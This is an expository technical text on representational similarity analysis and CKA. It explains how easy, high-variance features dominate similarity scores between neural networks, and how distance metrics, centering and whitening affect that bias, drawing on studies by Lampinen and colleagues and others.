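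An example shows how this reduces the variance that a hard feature explains. Suppose a layer stores the number of ones among the four bits in four units, which switch from 0 to 1 when the count reaches one, two, three and four. The first unit minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth equals the parity for every input, so a linear output can read parity without error. But over random inputs, parity explains only one seventh of the variance in these units. The rest comes from differences in the count that don't affect parity, such as the difference between one and three. All of this activity helps compute the hard feature, but a regression from the feature's value alone misses most of its variance.

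To count such activity, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the feature's value in the regression with a list $e(I)$ of 16 entries, one for each possible pattern of the four bits. The entry for the input's own pattern is 1 and the others are 0:

$$R_{\text{patterns}}^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W e(I) - \phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

Any function of the four bits is linear in $e(I)$, so this version captures every encoding that doesn't mix in other inputs. In the invented layer above, it would explain all the variance.

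The gap remained large even by this measure in networks that had learned both features together. It disappeared only when the hard feature had also come first in training, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more than the easy feature. Learning order and multiple encodings together account for the gap in these small networks.

However, the second measure can overstate how strongly the hard feature is represented, because it also includes activity that passes on one of the four bits but plays no part in computing parity. Even in untrained networks, the 16 patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does. Some of the variance that closes the gap may therefore be carried over from the input.

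The measure also requires knowing in advance which inputs matter. Otherwise, variance from combinations of inputs is easy to miss. *ICON decomposition* (2026), for instance, presents a method for dividing a representation's variance among known properties of an image, but the method doesn't attribute variance from interactions between independent properties to any of them. Parity is entirely an interaction between bits, since no single bit provides any information about it.

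### Prevalence, output position and number of classes

A feature's frequency, like its difficulty, affects how much variance it explains in a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained MLPs on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half of the inputs and the other in a tenth. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers attribute this to common features receiving more weight updates in training, so that the network learns them earlier.

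Part of the effect may simply follow from how often each feature occurs. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula for $R_f^2$ is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. Even if both features moved the activity equally far, the rarer one would explain only 36% as much variance.

Some evidence from larger models supports the learning-order explanation. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that OLMo language models learn the features needed for a task faster when the training data contain more examples of that task. However, this result concerns learning speed, not variance.

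When a Transformer outputs features one after another, a feature's position in the output can affect how strongly the network represents it. Lampinen and colleagues trained encoder-decoder Transformers on 128 datasets of letter strings, each with eight features to report in a random order. In the last layer of the decoder, which writes the answers, features that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance. Position had little effect in the encoder, which reads the input.

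The number of possible answers also affects how strongly a feature is represented. In another experiment, Transformers read English sentences generated from a small grammar and reported several properties of each sentence. In the decoder, a noun's identity explained far more variance than its grammatical number (singular or plural). Each possible answer has its own output, so the activity just before the outputs must separate many nouns but only two grammatical numbers.

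The dominant feature can depend on the layer. For strings of nested brackets, the decoder's last layer mostly reflected the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, while the encoder's last layer mostly reflected how deeply the brackets were nested. A researcher comparing two such models could reach different conclusions depending on which layer they used.

### Tests of whether the network uses the weak feature

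A regression shows only that activity varies with a feature. The network might compute its answer from something other than the 5% of variance that parity explains. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in the MLP by changing the activity directly.

For each feature, they took the difference between the activity that the regression predicts when the feature is present and when it is absent, which is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ in the notation above. They then shifted the network's activity on every test input by positive or negative multiples of this difference and computed the network's outputs from the shifted activity. Shifts along the easy feature's direction flipped all of the network's answers for that feature and none for the hard feature, parity. Shifts along parity's direction flipped all of the parity answers, and changed the easy feature's answers only when the shift was extremely large.

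Smaller pushes were enough for parity, the hard feature, which fits the formula. If two balanced features explain 50% and 5% of the variance, the first feature's difference vector is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long as the second's. The output for parity can be just as reliable because larger output weights can compensate for the weaker signal.

Another test removed principal components from the network's activity. With only the two largest components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. Removing the largest components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature first.

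Hard features become harder to find as the number of easy features grows. In networks trained on one hard feature and one easy one, the hard feature separated the inputs along the third principal component. Each additional easy feature moved the hard feature back by one component, to the sixth when there were four easy features. Researchers often plot only the first two or three components, and in networks like these they would miss a feature that determines half or a fifth of the outputs.

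These tests show that the network uses the activity the regressions found, but they don't show that it uses nothing else. Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2025 that a strong push along one direction can override other signals that normally contribute to the same answer.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Features that are easier to learn are not always represented more strongly. In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, with ten possible values for each. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the slowest. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance in the final pooling layer, which averages activity over the image. ResNets are convolutional networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. In these networks, shape explained the most variance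 in the pooling layer, after a brief period early in training when colour dominated.

The paper suggests that residual connections may favour features that require combining information over a large area. The Transformer encoders, which also have residual connections, favoured features spread over a large part of the input. But adding residual connections to MLPs did not change how strongly they represented easy features relative to hard ones, so the connections alone can't be the cause.

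The preference for shape also depended on the dataset. When the researchers reduced each feature to two classes, shape still explained the most variance, but by a smaller margin. When they also added two irrelevant objects to every image, colour and texture explained more variance than shape, even though the network still had to report only on the original object.

Another exception occurred with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Without dropout, every optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) produced MLPs in which the easy feature dominated. With moderate dropout, the easy feature still dominated under plain gradient descent, but under the widely used optimiser Adam, the hard feature explained slightly more variance. This reversal appeared only once training had converged. When accuracy on the hard feature was between 90% and 95%, the easy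 feature still explained more.

Transformers trained on letter strings kept roughly the same order of features with and without dropout, even above 99% accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect models trained on complex tasks, which rarely converge fully, to resemble the MLPs before the reversal. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction. *Representation biases* also says that the biases generally persist under different optimisers and dropout, but this statement leaves out the result for Adam.

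### Larger models and natural data

These networks were all small, and their features were artificial. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nobody knows in advance which features such a network computes, so they extracted 10,000 directions from its penultimate layer. They rated a direction as complex if a linear classifier could recover it only from the network's late layers. Simple directions responded to features such as grass, sky and lines, and the most complex ones to whiskers and insect legs.

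Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. They also tended to be less important, measured by the average size of their contribution to a class's score. But removing the most complex features step by step noticeably reduced performance. Fel and colleagues concluded that many features with little individual importance matter a great deal together, and called them "support features".

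The 2025 paper cites this study as evidence of similar biases in larger models. The learning order matches, but the study doesn't test whether the variance a feature explains can be out of proportion to its importance. It measured how much features contributed to the output, not how much variance they explained, and its complex features each contributed less, whereas both features in the MLP had equal roles. Fel and colleagues also note that features present in more images score as more important, so frequency may account for part of the pattern.

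Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, applied the idea to language models that know a fact in one language but not in another. They trained Transformers of about two million parameters on invented biographical facts in two artificial languages. Every model could recall facts in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. They hypothesised that the language's identity dominates the representation if it is easy to recognise and helps predict the answer, as it does when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. In support of this, accuracy across languages was lowest when they strengthened the correlation between language and answer.

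They also compared how similar a model's activity was for the same fact in both languages with how similar it was within one language. This score had a 0.97 correlation with accuracy across languages. Here, a dominant easy feature went together with a real difference in what the models could do. The correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, because the share of facts given in both languages also varied between models and strongly predicted accuracy.

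In large language models, variance can be far more concentrated than in the MLP. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream, the running sum of activity that passes from layer to layer. Keeping only eight dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance, but the model could barely predict the next word. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 3,441.

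Networks may represent some features more strongly for reasons that have little to do with how easy or hard the features are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied models in which a few activation values are vastly larger than the rest. It tested sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a model's activity from a small number of active features. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance related to content unexplained.

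These studies make it likely that a few directions also dominate similarity scores between large models. But none of them repeats, at that scale, the controlled comparison of an easy and a hard feature that matter equally to the output, so the size of this effect in a large language model is unknown.

### Is "bias" the right word?

In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues discussed an objection to their use of the word "biases" for these differences in variance. According to the objection, the word wrongly suggests that the representation is distorted, since the differences in variance follow from real differences between the features and have real consequences.

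Some of their own results support the objection. A network has to store intermediate results to compute parity, but not to read out one bit. The hard feature's answers are also easier to flip, which may make them less robust to disturbances. In a 2024 experiment, they trained new classifiers on an MLP's activity to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one, so variance affected what the classifiers learned.

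They reply that the word applies above all to the conclusions researchers draw. An analysis that treats variance as importance will direct attention to some of the features a system computes and away from others, whatever one calls the differences in the network. They had made a similar point about the phrase "computational role" in the 2024 paper. One could say that a harder feature has a different role because computing it takes more steps, but defining "role" that way would not change the measurements.

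The reply is convincing if the aim is to find out what a system computes. But if the aim is to predict what a classifier will learn from the representation, variance is useful information and needs no correction. Even so, the objection is hard to reconcile with the experiments on training order. Those networks computed the same two features and behaved similarly on held-out inputs, but the features' shares of the variance depended on which one the network had learned first, which no difference between the features can explain.

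## What does RSA report when the computed features are known?

A score that tracked computational similarity would rise with the number of features two networks share. If every network computes two features, pairs that share both should score highest, followed by pairs that share one, then pairs that share none. If every feature has equal variance, the CKA formula in section 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0 for these cases. Real networks also carry other activity, so the exact values will differ, but the order should hold. Checking this order requires networks whose features are known, and the simplest way to get them is to train networks to compute chosen features.

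### Networks trained on colour, shape or texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They used two common image-network designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained each network to classify only one of the three properties. They then compared the networks using RSA, with correlation distance and Pearson correlation, on ten images of each combination.

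Pairs of networks trained on the same property scored much higher than pairs trained on different properties. The network's design and the choice of layer had little effect by comparison. The scores still depended mainly on the trained property when shape and texture were fairly strongly correlated in the training images. RSA can therefore detect a shared task when each network has only one task.

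The size of the scores is harder to interpret. Two networks trained to recognise textures had an average similarity of 0.408 (95% interval 0.394 to 0.420), while two trained to recognise shapes, an easier task, had 0.624 (0.615 to 0.632). Two untrained networks scored 0.619 (0.542 to 0.702), about the same as the shape-trained pair and far higher than the texture-trained pair. The gap between shape and texture also appeared with a second set of images, which showed large letters made of small copies of another letter.

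Trained networks also resembled untrained ones more than they resembled networks trained on a different property, although neither kind of pair shares a learned feature. A likely reason is that training weakens the properties a network doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen could still decode those properties from the trained networks better than chance, but usually less accurately than before training.

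The formula from section 2 shows how this could produce the result. Suppose an untrained network represents shape, texture and colour with equal variance, and training reduces the variance of the two properties a task doesn't need to a fifth of its original value. A network trained on shape has a CKA of 0.78 with the untrained network, but only 0.41 with a network trained on texture. The untrained network scores higher because it still represents all three properties at full variance.

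### An easy and a hard way to predict one label

Hermann and Lampinen also trained MLPs on lists of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy, linear feature, and the other half a hard one, the "exclusive or" of two bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did, from 50%, which makes it useless, to 100%. They also trained multi-task networks to output both features separately.

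Two networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature were much more similar under RSA than two networks that had to rely on the hard feature because their easy feature was useless. The multi-task networks closely resembled the networks with the perfectly predictive easy feature, even though they also output the hard feature. CKA gave a similar pattern, as did RSA with Euclidean distance.

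The comparison between easy and hard features is not entirely fair. The hard feature gave the wrong label for a tenth of the inputs, and there were only 256 training examples. Networks that relied on it may have memorised the exceptions differently, which would make them look less alike regardless of how hard the feature is. Memorisation doesn't explain why the multi-task networks looked so similar to the easy-feature ones, but an experiment in which every feature determines its own output exactly is still needed.

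### Networks trained on pairs of features

Lampinen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024. Each of their MLPs learned two features, which ranged in difficulty from the value of a bit to the parity of four bits (their sum modulo 2). They trained five networks from different random starting weights for each pair of features and compared all of them by RSA, with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. (Cosine distance, which the next section takes up, gave similar results.)

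RSA did not rank the pairs of networks as a faithful measure would. It scored two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 as less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only linear features. In some cases, it scored a network as more similar to networks that computed entirely different features than to another network that computed the same ones.

It seems odd that two networks with the same task could both be closer to a third network with a different task than to each other. Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 paper helps explain this by noting that the easier tasks used the same input units as the hard ones. As section 3 described, a network that computes parity also carries a lot of information about the individual bits, and a network that outputs one of those bits represents that bit strongly.

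A simplified calculation shows how this can reverse the order. Suppose two parity networks both carry the same information about the input bits, with variance $s$, and each also has activity of its own, with variance $p$, from its particular way of computing parity. A third network carries only the information about the bits. If we ignore the small variance of parity itself, the scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{parity},\text{parity}) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+p^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(\text{parity},\text{bits}) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+p^2}}$$

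The second score is the square root of the first, so it is higher when $p$ is above zero. If $s$ and $p$ are equal, the two parity networks score 0.50 with each other and 0.71 with the simpler third network. The first score is lower because both parity networks have private activity, while the third network has none. If both parity networks also represent parity, with a sixth of the variance of the bits, the scores change only to 0.51 and 0.70.

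This calculation is a possible explanation, not a measurement from the trained networks, but it shows that the reversal can occur without noise or a failure to learn.

### A network that computes both features

The 2025 paper also compares networks that compute both an easy and a hard feature with networks that compute only one of them, using five networks for each combination. A network with both features shares one feature with each single-feature network, so a faithful measure should place it about equally far from both kinds. Instead, Lampinen and colleagues found that under RSA the two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones.

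The variance weighting in the CKA formula is enough to produce such a gap, as the idealised table in section 2 showed.

It does not explain why the hard-only networks in the same comparison did not look particularly similar to one another. These networks all computed the same single feature, with no easy feature to dominate the score. The formula would give them a CKA of 1 because it assumes that every network represents a feature along one direction and that nothing else varies. The low scores must come from activity outside that direction.

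### Overstated and understated similarity

In these experiments, RSA overstates similarity when two systems share a dominant feature but differ in weaker ones, and understates it when they compute the same hard feature but represent the steps differently.

A high RSA score from a shared easy feature reflects a real similarity. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network that computes both features resembles the one that computes only the easy feature because some of their computations are the same. But it does not follow that the rest of their computations match. A researcher who saw only the score could not tell that one network has an ability the other lacks.

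"Exclusive or" shows how similarity can be understated. Hermann and Lampinen compared two tiny networks with two hidden units each, which use the two methods from section 1. In one, the units detect "at least one is true" and "both are true". In the other, they detect "only the first is true" and "only the second is true". The squared distances between the hidden patterns for the four possible inputs are:

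| Pair of inputs | "At least one" and "both" | "Only first" and "only second" |
|---|---|---|
| neither, only first | 1 | 1 |
| neither, only second | 1 | 1 |
| neither, both | 2 | 0 |
| only first, only second | 0 | 2 |
| only first, both | 1 | 1 |
| only second, both | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between the columns is −1, although the networks give the same answer for every input. The value is this extreme partly because there are only four inputs. If the same four cases recur across a large set of inputs, the correlation rises to −0.14. Linear CKA is 0.2 for both sets of inputs.

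In both networks, the answer to "exclusive or" accounts for one third of the variance. In the first network, the other two thirds reflect how many of the statements are true. In the second, they reflect which of the two is true when only one is. These two quantities are uncorrelated, so they add nothing to the numerator of CKA. The shared answer contributes $(1/3)^2$ to the numerator, and the denominator is $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2$, which gives a CKA of 0.2.

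Pairs of trained networks usually score higher than this. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a large hidden layer probably contains units that partly follow each method, so two networks overlap even if they favour different methods.

Whether such a low score is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. The two small networks use different mechanisms, and their RDMs reflect that. Someone studying the steps of a computation would want a measure that separates them. The score is wrong only as a measure of computational similarity, because the networks compute the same feature. An overstated score is harder to defend, because a network that lacks the hard feature differs from one that has it in both what it computes and how.

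Neuroscientists often estimate how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and treat the result as a "noise ceiling", the best score a model could be expected to reach. This assumes that the activity they can't predict this way is mostly noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that if people's brains represent some hard features in incompatible ways, some of that unpredicted activity is a real part of the computation.

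Among the networks trained on several features, those with only easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched one another. An easy-feature network used as a model of the hard-feature networks would therefore exceed the ceiling, even though it cannot solve the hard tasks that all of them solve. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim to have shown that brains differ in this way. They cite a study of language comprehension in which people shared only a few dimensions of brain activity, and most of the activity that was explainable within a person lay outside those dimensions. This finding does not establish what the unshared activity does.

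All the MLP results come from small networks and artificial features, and parity is an unusually hard feature. With five networks per condition, there are only ten pairs trained on the same task, and each network belongs to four of them. These results show that the order of the scores can be wrong, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it is wrong for networks trained on ordinary data. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets of entangled features could behave differently.

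### Same task, different behaviour on new inputs

So far, experimenters have controlled what each network computes by choosing its training task. That works as long as the networks generalise in the same way. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested networks that had learned the same task but behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs.

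They trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. People have worked out by hand how a two-layer Transformer can do this. The first layer calculates the nesting depth of each position, and the second uses these depths to find the matching bracket. The trained networks appeared to work similarly.

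Friedman and colleagues trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 dimensions, with three random starts for each width. All networks eventually became almost perfect on a test of bracket arrangements that were absent from the training data, but their accuracy varied on a test of strings with deeper nesting. The widest networks reached their best accuracy on the deeper strings early in training and then got worse.

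The researchers measured the CKA between networks of the same width on the second layer's "keys" and "queries", the vectors that determine which earlier position the network takes information from. They also counted how often two networks predicted the same symbol when the correct symbol was a closing bracket. Wider networks had higher CKA scores, but their predictions agreed less often on inputs outside the training distribution.

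The researchers had expected CKA on the keys and queries to follow the predictions, because these vectors encode the depths that the matching step depends on. A plot for one of the widest networks suggests why small differences could matter. The network's vectors still partly separated the unfamiliar depths, but less clearly than the familiar ones, which led to wrong predictions.

The result also depended on which part of the network they compared. On the deeply nested strings, CKA followed the changes in prediction agreement during training most closely when it was computed on the output of the second layer's MLP. A researcher who chose this component could have concluded that CKA tracks behaviour fairly well, but could not have known from the task beforehand that it was the right choice.

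Friedman and colleagues did not measure how much variance each feature explained, so their experiment cannot show whether a dominant feature kept the CKA scores high. It also included only three networks per width. It adds to the MLP results by showing that networks with the same training data and nearly perfect accuracy on familiar nesting depths can still differ in what they compute, and that networks with more similar representations can disagree more.

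## Does cosine distance, or another metric, change the picture?

Most of the scores in the last section came from Euclidean distances, which depend on how far a feature moves the activity. Cosine distance ignores how large a pattern is, but it gives exactly the same scores in the idealised case from section 2 and made little difference in trained networks. Some other choices change the scores but introduce other problems.

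### What an analyst can choose

*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) treats the distance between patterns and the statistic that compares RDMs as separate choices, and an analyst can combine almost any distance with any statistic. CKA needs a kernel instead of a distance. In both RSA and CKA, the analyst also has to choose what to center.

These are the common distances between two patterns $x$ and $y$, written as rows with one number per unit:

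| Distance | Definition |
|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | $\lVert x-y\rVert^2$ |
| Euclidean | $\lVert x-y\rVert$ |
| Cosine | $1 - \dfrac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$ |
| Correlation | cosine distance after subtracting each pattern's own average over the units |
| Squared Mahalanobis | $(x-y)\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise |
| Crossnobis | the average of $(x_m-y_m)\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_n-y_n)^\top$ over pairs of different runs $m$ and $n$ |

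"Centering" can refer to several operations. CKA subtracts each unit's average over the inputs. Doing the same before RSA does not change Euclidean distances, because every pattern shifts by the same amount, but it does change cosine distances. Pearson correlation between RDMs subtracts each RDM's average distance, while a plain cosine between them does not.

Leaving the RDMs uncentered hides hard features even more. In the example with variances of 0.50 and 0.05, the cosine between RDMs of squared distances is then 0.995 for networks that share only the easy feature. It is 0.550 for networks that share only the hard one, which is only slightly more than the 0.545 for networks that share neither.

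Centering also doesn't make a score stable. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) derives kernel alignment with and without centering for versions of a four-neuron code that differ only in one angle. Both scores vary with the angle, and both equal $\sqrt{2/3}$ (about 0.82) for the two least similar versions.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that the choice of distance or kernel determines which changes to the representations leave the final score unchanged. Euclidean distance stays the same when all patterns shift by the same amount, and cosine distance stays the same when each pattern is rescaled separately. Both can change when a feature's direction is stretched, so neither removes the extra weight given to high-variance features.

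### Why cosine distance gives the same score

Suppose that the patterns are centered and all have the same length $r$. Then

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2r^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$$

Dividing by $2r^2$ gives

$$\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2r^2} = 1 - \frac{x\cdot y}{r^2}$$

The right side is the cosine distance, so each entry of the cosine RDM is the corresponding squared Euclidean entry divided by the same constant. This division does not change any of the usual statistics for comparing RDMs.

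The idealised case meets this condition. Every feature is either +1 or −1, so the squared length of every pattern is the sum of the features' variances, 0.55 in the example. The squared distances of 0, 0.2, 2.0 and 2.2 become cosine distances of 0, 0.18, 1.82 and 2. A difference in the easy feature still counts ten times as much as a difference in the hard one.

Cosine distance divides all the activity in a pattern by the same number. This makes the patterns equally long but doesn't change the proportions within each pattern, including the imbalance between features.

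In network A from section 1, the response to a red circle is (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine distance to any other response is undefined. After centering, the four patterns are (±1, ±0.5), all with a squared length of 1.25. Their cosine distances are 0.4, 1.6 and 2, which are the squared Euclidean distances 1, 4 and 5 divided by 2.5, so colour outweighs shape by four to one under either metric.

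### The easy and the hard feature under other measures

The table gives scores for two networks that each compute one easy feature (variance 0.50) and one hard feature (variance 0.05). The networks share only the easy feature or only the hard one. As before, the features are independent, there are many inputs, and nothing else varies.

| Measure | Share only the easy feature | Share only the hard feature |
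|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean or cosine distance, Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Any of these distances, Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Whitening each representation first | 0.50 | 0.50 |

**Euclidean distance.** The square roots of the four squared distances are 0, 0.45, 1.41 and 1.48. Because the unshared features are independent, the covariance between the two RDMs equals the variance of the average distance across two groups of input pairs, those that agree on the shared feature and those that differ. If the easy feature is shared, the averages are 0.22 and 1.45, and their variance is 0.375. Dividing by the total variance of the distances, 0.401, gives a score of 0.94. If the hard feature is shared, the averages are 0.71 and 0.97, the variance is 0.017, and the score is 0.04. Taking the square root helps a little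 because it makes large distances more alike.

Spearman correlation replaces the four distances with equally spaced ranks. A difference in the easy feature raises a pair's rank by two, and a difference in the hard feature raises it by one. The variances are therefore in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives shares of 0.80 and 0.20. Euclidean, squared Euclidean and cosine distances put the pairs in the same order here, so all three give the same result.

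The Spearman scores are the same for any imbalance between the two features. Using ranks therefore reduces the bias when the easy feature has more than twice the variance of the hard one, but increases it when the ratio is below 2. For example, at a ratio of 1.1, squared distances give 0.55 and 0.45, while ranks still give 0.80 and 0.20.

The advantage also depends on low noise. Suppose 45 directions of independent noise, each with variance 0.01, fill the missing 0.45 of the variance in both networks. The noise then often reverses the order of two pairs that differ only in whether the hard feature agrees. The Spearman score falls from 0.20 to about 0.06 for networks that share the hard feature, but only from 0.80 to 0.75 for networks that share the easy one.

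Whitening divides the activity along each direction by its standard deviation, which gives both features a variance of 1. CKA is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50, whichever feature the networks share. But the analyst can't tell features from noise in advance, so whitening also raises every noise direction to a variance of 1. Full whitening is therefore sensitive to small noise in the same way as CCA in section 2, and it has the full linear invariance that Kornblith and colleagues rejected.

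The weighting can also sit between these extremes. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) compares CKA with a measure that uses the nuclear norm of $X^\top Y$, which is the sum of its singular values, where CKA uses the squared Frobenius norm. It then divides by the norms of $X$ and $Y$ instead of the norms of their covariances. In the idealised case, this amounts to

$$\frac{\sum_f \sqrt{a_f b_f}}{\sqrt{\sum_f a_f\;\sum_f b_f}}$$

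A shared feature now counts in proportion to its variance instead of its variance squared. The two scores are 0.91 and 0.09, so the easy feature outweighs the hard one by 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

### The same test on trained networks

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues repeated their comparison of MLPs trained on different pairs of features with each combination of cosine or Euclidean distance and Pearson or Spearman correlation. They describe the results as qualitatively similar for all four combinations.

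This fits the table, where changing the distance or the statistic changes the scores, but the easy feature still scores higher. It also fits earlier experiments in which Hermann and Lampinen found a similar bias with correlation distance. The appendix compares the overall patterns, not how much the scores change, so the hard features may well have had more influence on the scores under Spearman correlation.

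None of these choices is likely to fix the other error from section 4, the low scores between networks that compute the same hard feature, because changing the distance cannot make the networks share activity that only one of them has.

### Noise normalisation and whitened RDMs

Neuroscientists often prefer the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the activity along each direction by the noise in that direction. Schütt and colleagues explain that this is appealing because, once the noise is equal in all directions, the distances capture the information any linear readout could obtain. A feature's weight in the distance then depends on its variance relative to the noise.

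Noise normalisation helps a hard feature only if the noise is smaller along that feature's direction than along the easy feature's. If the noise is equal in all directions, normalisation changes nothing, and the scores stay at 0.99 and 0.01. They become 0.50 and 0.50 only if the noise variance is ten times larger along the easy feature's direction. An ordinary trained network gives the same response every time it receives the same input, so it has no noise covariance to estimate. Using the covariance over inputs instead is full whitening, which has the problems described above.

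The crossnobis distance adds the cross-validation described in section 2. Its estimates can be negative, and Schütt and colleagues note that they scatter evenly around zero when the true distance is zero. Cross-validation makes the estimates less precise. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise with noise grows by a factor of $M/(M-1)$ with $M$ runs. This part doubles with two runs and rises by 11% with ten.

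They also recommend choosing the statistic for comparing RDMs based on the distance used to build them. Pearson correlation suits ordinary distances. Cross-validated distances have a meaningful zero, which Pearson correlation would discard, so a cosine between RDMs suits them better. Rank correlations are appropriate if a model predicts only the order of the distances, and Kendall's $\tau_A$ is the better rank correlation if the model predicts ties.

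Their preferred measure, the whitened unbiased RDM cosine similarity, combines cross-validated distances with a correction for correlations between the errors in those distances. For normally distributed data, it distinguished between competing models almost as reliably as the best possible test. But the whitening applies to the errors in the RDM and leaves the variances of the representation unchanged. Without cross-validation, the measure equals linear CKA, so the networks in the table still score 0.99 and 0.01.

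### When cosine distance does change the result

Cosine and squared Euclidean distance are no longer equivalent when patterns differ in length. Suppose a brain region responds to a high-contrast image with the same pattern as to a low-contrast one, but three times as strongly. The cosine distance between the two responses is zero, so the RDM contains no information about contrast. This is a problem if the region's function is to signal contrast, but it helps if response strength is a nuisance, as in the section 2 example, where two systems with unrelated features both responded more strongly to the same half of the images. Their Pearson RSA score of 0.15 would fall to zero with cosine distance.

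Cosine can misrepresent similarity even though it ignores vector length. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared the cosine similarity of word embeddings from the language model BERT with human judgements. Cosine underestimated how similar frequent words are to other words and to other uses of the same word. The number of meanings a word has did not explain this. Zhou and colleagues suspect that frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the embedding space.

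A large average pattern $m$ can also affect cosine distance if the analyst doesn't subtract it. If $m$ is at right angles to all the features, it lengthens every pattern by the same factor, and the RSA score stays the same. If $m$ points along a feature's direction, changes in that feature mostly make patterns longer or shorter, which cosine distance ignores.

The effect can reverse the scores. If an average pattern of length 5 is added along the easy feature's direction in each network of the 0.50/0.05 example, then with cosine distance and Pearson correlation, networks that share only the easy feature score 0.04, and networks that share only the hard one score 0.93. The addition doesn't change the computation, since the next layer can cancel a constant shift by adjusting its constant terms. Cosine distance gives the hard feature more weight here only because the average lies along the easy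 feature's direction.

The scaling of individual dimensions can be just as arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed linear models used to recommend products. These models give each user and item an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and use the inner product of the two lists to predict which items a user will choose. Under one common training objective, multiplying a dimension by some number in all user embeddings and dividing it by the same number in all item embeddings changes the cosine similarities between items, but not the predictions or the value of the objective. In an extreme case, one choice of scaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero.

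A second objective, which penalises large user and item embeddings separately, removes this freedom, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting scaling gives the most useful similarities. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they tested only linear models. Changing the scaling also changes Euclidean distances, so the result is no reason to use them instead of cosine distance.

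### Oversized dimensions in language models

In some language models, a few units have such large values that they alone determine most distances. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these units "rogue dimensions" and studied them in four Transformers: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum over units, so they could calculate how much each unit contributes. In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 units contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words). In two older models that give each word a fixed embedding, no unit contributed more than about a tenth.

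These units could contribute a lot to the average without affecting which pairs look similar, if they contributed equally to every pair. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and compared the new similarities with the old ones. After they removed one unit from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one unit was removed and 23% after three were. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

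They then set individual units to zero and measured how much the model's predicted words changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the units that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Across the models, oversized units often affected predictions more than typical units did, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. Many of the oversized units responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in a text.

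These similarities are between tokens within one model, and the study did not compare models with RSA. But an RDM built from them would mostly reflect the same few units. Two models could then look alike because both mark full stops strongly, or different because only one does.

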